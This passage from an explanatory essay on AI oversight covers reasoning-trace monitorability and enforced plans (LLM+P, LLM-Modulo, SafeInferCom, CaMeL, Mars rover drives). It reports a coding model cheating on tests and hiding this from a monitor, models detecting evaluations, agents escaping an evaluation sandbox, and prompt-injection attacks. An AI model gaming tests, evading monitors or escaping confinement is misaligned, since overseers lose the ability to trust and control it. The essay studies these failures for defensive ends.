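Tests of this kind also depend on models writing the same way in tests as in ordinary use. In another study from November, reported by Exame, OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions OpenAI analysed. Some of this difference is reasonable, since only the first setting was a test, but traces from tests may still not represent the ones overseers will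 have to read.

### Training traces to be more informative

Training might also make traces more informative, rather than less. Earlier attempts rewarded a model when a monitor judged it correctly, but the gains were limited and inconsistent, and the model might learn to produce traces that work only for that monitor. Anwar and colleagues instead tried to increase the mutual information between trace and output, given the prompt. This measures how much reading the trace reduces a reader's uncertainty about what the model will do, beyond what the prompt already reveals. Their training uses no monitor and doesn't require anyone to label behaviour as good or bad.

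For each prompt *x*, the model writes *n* traces, each followed by an output. Trace *z*ᵢ, with output *o*ᵢ, gets the reward

*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) × [log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log((1/*n*) Σ*ₖ* *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))]

Here |*o*ᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. The first logarithm depends on the output's probability after its own trace, and the second on its average probability after all the traces for that prompt. Suppose the robot's model writes four traces and, after the first, outputs the command to take the red box. If this command has a probability of 0.9 after the first trace and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.3. Without the division by length, the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the command were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be log 1 = 0, because reading the trace would not help anyone predict which box the robot was about to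 take.

The researchers added two refinements. They gave the same reward to the most informative quarter of the traces for each prompt, so that training concentrates on the less informative ones. They also limited how far the model could move from its original way of turning a trace into an output. Without this limit, the model could adopt a private code, such as the swap of "left" and "right" described earlier. The limit discourages such a code because the model would have to respond differently to the same words. But it preserves whatever meanings the words had for the original model, so it can't correct a code that was there from the start.

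Anwar and colleagues first applied the method to the model they had trained to write short traces. It recovered 56.3% of the lost score on the science questions while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. It recovered only 23.6% of the lost score on competition mathematics.

They also tested it on a small coding model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide this from a monitor. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones.

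| Coding model | Cheats | Correct solutions | Cheats the monitor caught | Other solutions it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After it, without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After it, with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Anwar and colleagues prefer the version with the limit, which produced far more correct solutions and few false alarms. But the version without the limit does better on the score from the previous section, the true positive rate times the true negative rate, with about 0.44 against 0.36. Which version is more useful depends on how harmful false alarms are. Even with the limit, the monitor missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

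The model also cheated much less. Most of the gain in correct solutions came from the new traces, because the original model would also have tended to write correct code after traces like these. In the customer service experiment, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained. The more honest behaviour is welcome, but it makes the method harder to assess as an oversight tool, because the method changed both what the models did and how openly they wrote about it.

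The benefits were smaller for a model that nobody had deliberately damaged. Two monitors read partial traces and predicted whether the model would go on to give an unsafe response. Their accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points, to at most 75%, on three sets of harmful requests. For the model with shortened traces, the share of traces with at least one passage that measurably affected the final answer rose from 37.4% to 41.9%, but the margins of error overlap so much that this could be chance.

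In principle, a trace can also earn a high reward under this objective while leaving out everything that led to the answer, because ending with "so the answer is C" makes the output easy to predict. An earlier paper by Anwar and others, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, shows that some mutual information between trace and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to extract the information and use it well.

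Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they tested models with artificial faults, and that nobody knows whether the gains would carry over to stronger agents or survive further training. Their method applies directly to Astra's very short traces. If every trace for a prompt is empty, each one receives a reward of zero, so this training would push the model to write more. But the model could still answer without writing out its reasoning, and the next attempt to save tokens could shorten the traces again.

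## Can a learned system be made to act only on a plan that people can check?

A learned system acts only on a plan if a separate program carries out the plan and the system has no other way to act. A plan carried out this way is enforced. Shakey's plans were enforced because PLANEX took every step from the table that STRIPS produced.

Many AI agents write a to-do list before they start a task and tick off the items as they go. If an agent's commands go straight to its tools, no program checks them against the list. Like the rest of the trace, the list may influence the next command, but the agent can skip an item or do something that isn't listed.

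### Plans that a model finds and then loses

In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a reasoning model works out a correct plan and then outputs a wrong one. They gave three open models 500 planning problems, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and running a lift. Whenever a model wrote a word like "wait" or "alternatively", a program paused it and had the same model write out, on a separate branch, the plan it had reached so far. The program checked this plan with the validator VAL, discarded the branch and let the original trace continue. The extracted plans agreed with the ones people found in the same text in 87.5% of 128 test cases.

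The largest model, with 32 billion weights, failed 32 of the 100 lift problems. In 27 of these failures, the monitor had already found a valid plan in the model's trace. This happened in only 2 of the 54 failures on the other four kinds of problem. Conversely, about 30% of the model's correct final plans came after a trace in which the monitor had found no valid plan, although it may have misread some of these traces.

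A reader who approved the plan in the trace would have been wrong about what the robot did in those 27 cases. When the plan is enforced, text the model writes after approval does not change what the robot does.

### Using a classical planner

One way to get an enforced plan is to have the language model describe the problem and leave the planning to a classical planner. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, did this with GPT-4 in four steps:

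1. An expert writes the domain model, once for each kind of task.
2. GPT-4 reads a request in English, together with one worked example, and writes a formal problem file that lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal.
3. A classical planner called Fast Downward searches for a plan.
4. GPT-4 translates the plan back into English, or a robot carries it out.

The table gives the percentage of 20 tasks solved in each domain, whether or not the plan was the best possible.

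| Task | GPT-4 plans by itself | GPT-4 with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0 | 100 |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50 | 100 |
| Stacking blocks | 30 | 90 |
| Changing tyres | 15 | 90 |
| Storing crates | 25 | 85 |
| Building towers | 0 | 20 |
| Painting floor tiles | 0 | 0 |

Without the worked example, GPT-4 wrote no usable problem files, and the combined system solved no problems. When GPT-4 had the example, most failures came from errors in the problem file that made the task unsolvable. On the floor-tile problems, for example, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected. The planner then found no plan, so the user could at least see that something had gone wrong.

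The fourth step creates a smaller problem for oversight. A person who approves the English version is reading GPT-4's translation, while the robot runs the planner's list. To be sure of approving the real plan, they would have to read the list itself or a translation made by fixed rules.

### A valid plan for the wrong goal

Liu and colleagues also tried the system on a home robot with one gripper. The user asked it to move a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and throw away an empty soup can on a side table. GPT-4 wrote the correct goal, "bottle in pantry, can in recycle bin". The planner had the robot take the bottle along, bin the can on the way and then carry the bottle to the pantry. This plan required 22 units of travel, compared with 31 for the plan GPT-4 made by itself.

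Suppose that GPT-4 had swapped the two objects and written "can in pantry, bottle in recycle bin". The planner would have returned something like this:

1. Pick up the bottle.
2. Go to the side table and the recycle bin.
3. Put the bottle in the bin.
4. Pick up the can.
5. Go to the pantry.
6. Put the can in the pantry.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the domain model define every action? | yes |
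| Do each step's preconditions hold when it runs? | yes |
| Does the final state satisfy the goal in the problem file? | yes |
| Does the final state satisfy the user's request? | no program checks this |

The robot throws away the mustard and stores an empty can. The validator works correctly, because it only compares the plan with the problem file and never receives the user's request.

Errors in the goal are harder to notice than missing starting facts. In a simple planning problem, where preconditions only require facts to be true, a missing starting fact can rule out actions the robot needs, so there may be no plan. If GPT-4 leaves out part of the goal, such as a request to shut the door afterwards, any plan for the full goal also achieves the shorter one, so the planner can still find a plan and the user gets no warning. Liu and colleagues found that most failures made the task unsolvable,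 but this doesn't show how often a model would write a wrong but achievable goal when given less tidy requests.

A person can catch the swapped objects by reading the goal, which has only two conditions. For a request to tidy a whole flat, the goal would need hundreds of conditions, including ones that cover everything the robot should leave alone.

### Proposing and checking

The planner in LLM+P can solve only problems that fit its formal language. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed using the language model to suggest plans and separate programs to check them. A plan goes through a loop:

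1. The model proposes a plan.
2. Hard critics check it for correctness. One may be VAL, and others may check timing, budgets or the use of resources.
3. Soft critics judge matters such as style and the user's preferences. These can be language models.
4. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

The user or the executor gets a plan only if every hard critic accepts it. People take part once per domain, to correct a domain model that the language model helps to draft, and once per problem, to complete the request. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop itself because taking part in it would use too much of people's time. A person who keeps prompting the model may also unknowingly steer it to the right answer.

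With VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds and 70% of delivery problems. It solved only about 10% when the experimenters gave the blocks and actions misleading names, which makes no difference to a classical planner. Such renaming reduced GPT-4's success on first attempts even more, from 210 correct plans in 600 to 1 in 600. But the few plans the loop returned for the renamed problems were all correct according to VAL's domain model.

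The claim in the paper's title is based on results from 2023 and 2024 models. The 32-billion-parameter model in Xu and colleagues' study solved 79% of its block-stacking problems without a checker, though the two studies used different problems. Better models would make the loop faster, but an overseer would still want the checker.

The errors a checker misses also matter more when a model can try repeatedly. Suppose that 30% of a model's proposals are right, 65% contain errors the checker catches, and 5% contain errors it misses. If the model proposes one plan, there is a 5% chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts a plan, and each attempt has the same chances, the chance of ending with a wrong plan rises to 5 in 35, or about 14%.

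### Checking during the reasoning

SafeInferCom uses the monitor described above to intervene while the model is still reasoning. If the current plan is valid, the program stops the model and returns the plan. If the plan breaks a rule, the program sends the model the failed step and the reason it failed. If the same kind of error occurs at three checks in a row, the program prompts the model to try a new approach. If the plan is safe but unfinished, the model continues.

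| Method | Problems solved, 14 billion weights | Problems solved, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Stop at the first valid plan | 60.0% | 88.6% |
| SafeInferCom | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| Check only finished plans, up to three rounds | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| SafeInferCom in each of up to three rounds | 90.8% | 98.4% |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% |

For the model with 14 billion weights, checking only finished plans worked better than SafeInferCom alone, though it used about a quarter more tokens. A third model, with 7 billion weights, improved only from 10.4% to 14.2% with SafeInferCom, since a checker can reject bad plans but can't supply good ones.

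The last row of the table shows that a language model isn't needed when a full domain model exists and the planner can search it in time. Xu and colleagues target settings such as VirtualHome, a simulated household that had a validator but no ready-made planner. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 20% of tasks there by itself, 59% with SafeInferCom and 69% with SafeInferCom and further rounds. With the further rounds, it used more than six times as many tokens as it did by itself.

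Xu and colleagues limit their guarantee to the problem description given to the validator. The guarantee doesn't cover a misunderstood request, a condition missing from the domain model, or camera and motor errors. In their robot-arm demonstration, a vision model turned a photograph of some blocks into the starting facts. If the model had misread the photograph, the validator could have approved a plan for a different pile of blocks.

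### Running a program instead of a list

Office tasks often depend on values nobody knows in advance, such as an address in a document. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, therefore uses a short program as the enforced plan. It is mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read.

1. One language model sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
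2. An interpreter runs the program, and only the interpreter can use tools such as e-mail.
3. If the program needs something from a document, a second language model reads the document and returns the value. This model can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from, and checks a security policy before it uses a tool.

Suppose the request is to send the minutes of a meeting to the address in Anna's note. The program finds the note, gets the address from it and sends the minutes. If someone has added "also forward the company accounts" to the note, the second model may treat this as an instruction, but the program has no line that forwards the accounts. An attacker could still replace the address in the note with their own. To prevent this, the policy might require the user's approval before the interpreter sends anything to an address that came from a document.

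The program can't contain steps that depend on instructions nobody has read yet, so a request like "Do whatever Anna's note asks" doesn't fit the design. The user's request also contains no formal goal that a validator could check the program against. If the first model mistakenly writes a program that sends last month's minutes, the interpreter will run it as long as the policy allows.

### Two drives on Mars

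On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned largely by Claude. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used orbital images and slope data to find hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a path with waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners at JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, normally do this work.

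Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which was made for Mars rovers. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

The accounts differ on how much people contributed. JPL says the route was made "without the input of human route planners" and mentions only the simulation as a check. But NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* states in a caption that the rover's drivers determined the first part of the 10 December route from pictures the rover had taken of the ground ahead. Anthropic reports that JPL engineers also reviewed Claude's plans and made minor changes. In one place, pictures from the ground, which Claude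 hadn't seen, showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more precisely there. Anthropic makes Claude and so has an interest in calling the changes minor, but this specific example suggests that the review mattered.

Claude was bound by the plan because it could not change the route once the engineers had sent it. The plan did not fix every movement of the rover. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows that the rover's self-driving software compared several possible paths from moment to moment and chose one. It could choose only paths inside "keep-in zones" marked on the map. A person who had the waypoints and zones would have known which areas the software was allowed to use, but not the exact wheel tracks.

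Two successful drives are too few to estimate how often such plans would fail. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude would halve route-planning time. The remaining review is worth the time on Mars, where a mistake can end a mission. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

### No record, no action

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) requires a system to write a record with a verdict before it commits to anything lasting, such as storing a memory, approving a plan or updating an obligation. These records have a standard form and are separate from the model's reasoning trace. Each contains a claim, the kind of reasoning it requires, the evidence for it, the tests it has passed or failed, anything still missing, and the verdict.

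In one example, a rescue team is planning a route through a flood. A predictive model predicts with high confidence that the route will work, but other scores show that the situation is unlike those the model learned from. The system therefore records that the decision is postponed and requests a drone observation. It then adds the result to the record, without deleting the original claim, and approves a different route.

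The example is invented, and Chang and Chang report no performance results. They compare a record to an aircraft's flight recorder, which lets investigators find out what happened but doesn't fly the plane. A missing record would block the action, whereas a missing to-do list would not. But a language model might fill in the fields with a plausible argument that had little to do with its choice, so requiring a record doesn't guarantee that it is faithful.

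### The three tests

Enforced plans pass the first test because the executor or interpreter takes its steps from the plan. This holds only if the learned system cannot bypass the program that enforces the plan. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face even though they were supposed to be confined to an evaluation.

They pass the second test to the extent that someone has defined the actions. A domain model defines "pick up", a map defines a waypoint, and a tool's code defines what sending an e-mail does. The text of the e-mail has no such definition, so if a language model writes it, a person has to read it to know what the agent is about to tell someone.

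How far they pass the third test depends on the question. People can tell from the plan, the executor's rules and the values it receives what the system will do next, but not why it has this goal or this plan. In most of the designs, a language model has shaped the goal, the plan or both.

| Design | Who sets the formal goal? | Who defines the actions? | Who makes the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P | a language model, from the request | an expert | a classical planner |
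| LLM-Modulo | the user, with a language model's help | an expert, with a language model's help | a language model |
| CaMeL | nobody states one separately | the people who write the tools | a language model |

These designs restore the link between plan and action that STRIPS had, but much of the process that leads to the plan now happens inside a network. A model could choose a harmful goal and write a valid plan for it. The checkers could stop that plan only if it broke a rule someone had given them.

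### What enforcement costs

The first limitation is that this approach only covers tasks for which somebody has defined the actions and written the checks, or at least corrected a language model's drafts of them. Blocks and packages are easy to describe this way. For a request such as "make this report more convincing", a program can check the length and file format, but no domain model defines "convincing".

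Fixed plans also waste time when events don't go as expected. For more than two years after Perseverance landed, it carried out its activities at times that people on Earth had set in advance. Since October 2023, software on the rover has adjusted the schedule based on current conditions and how long activities actually take (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). The rover now spends much less time idle, and Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain of more than 10% in scientific productivity. But people on Earth can no longer tell from the schedule exactly when each activity will happen.

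Human review takes time too. A person can check a six-step plan for a home robot, but an agent that works all day may produce thousands of steps. If people approve those steps without reading them, the system enforces a plan that nobody has checked.

The strongest objection is that open-ended work can't be planned in advance. Someone looking for a fault in a large program doesn't know which file to open second until they have read the first. As Suchman argued about the canoe, a plan can guide such work without determining it. An agent could plan a few steps, wait for approval, and plan again once it has seen the results. But shorter plans need approval more often and reveal less about where the work is heading, so an overseer could approve many harmless steps that add up to something they would have refused.

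The keep-in zones on Mars suggest a compromise of enforcing limits on the actions while leaving their order open. A coding agent might be free to edit any file in one folder and run tests, but unable to use the internet. An overseer could then rule out some kinds of harm without predicting each step. But the agent could still tamper with the tests in that folder unless someone had thought to forbid it. A list of such limits, like McCarthy's list of everything that might stop a boat from crossing a river, is never complete.
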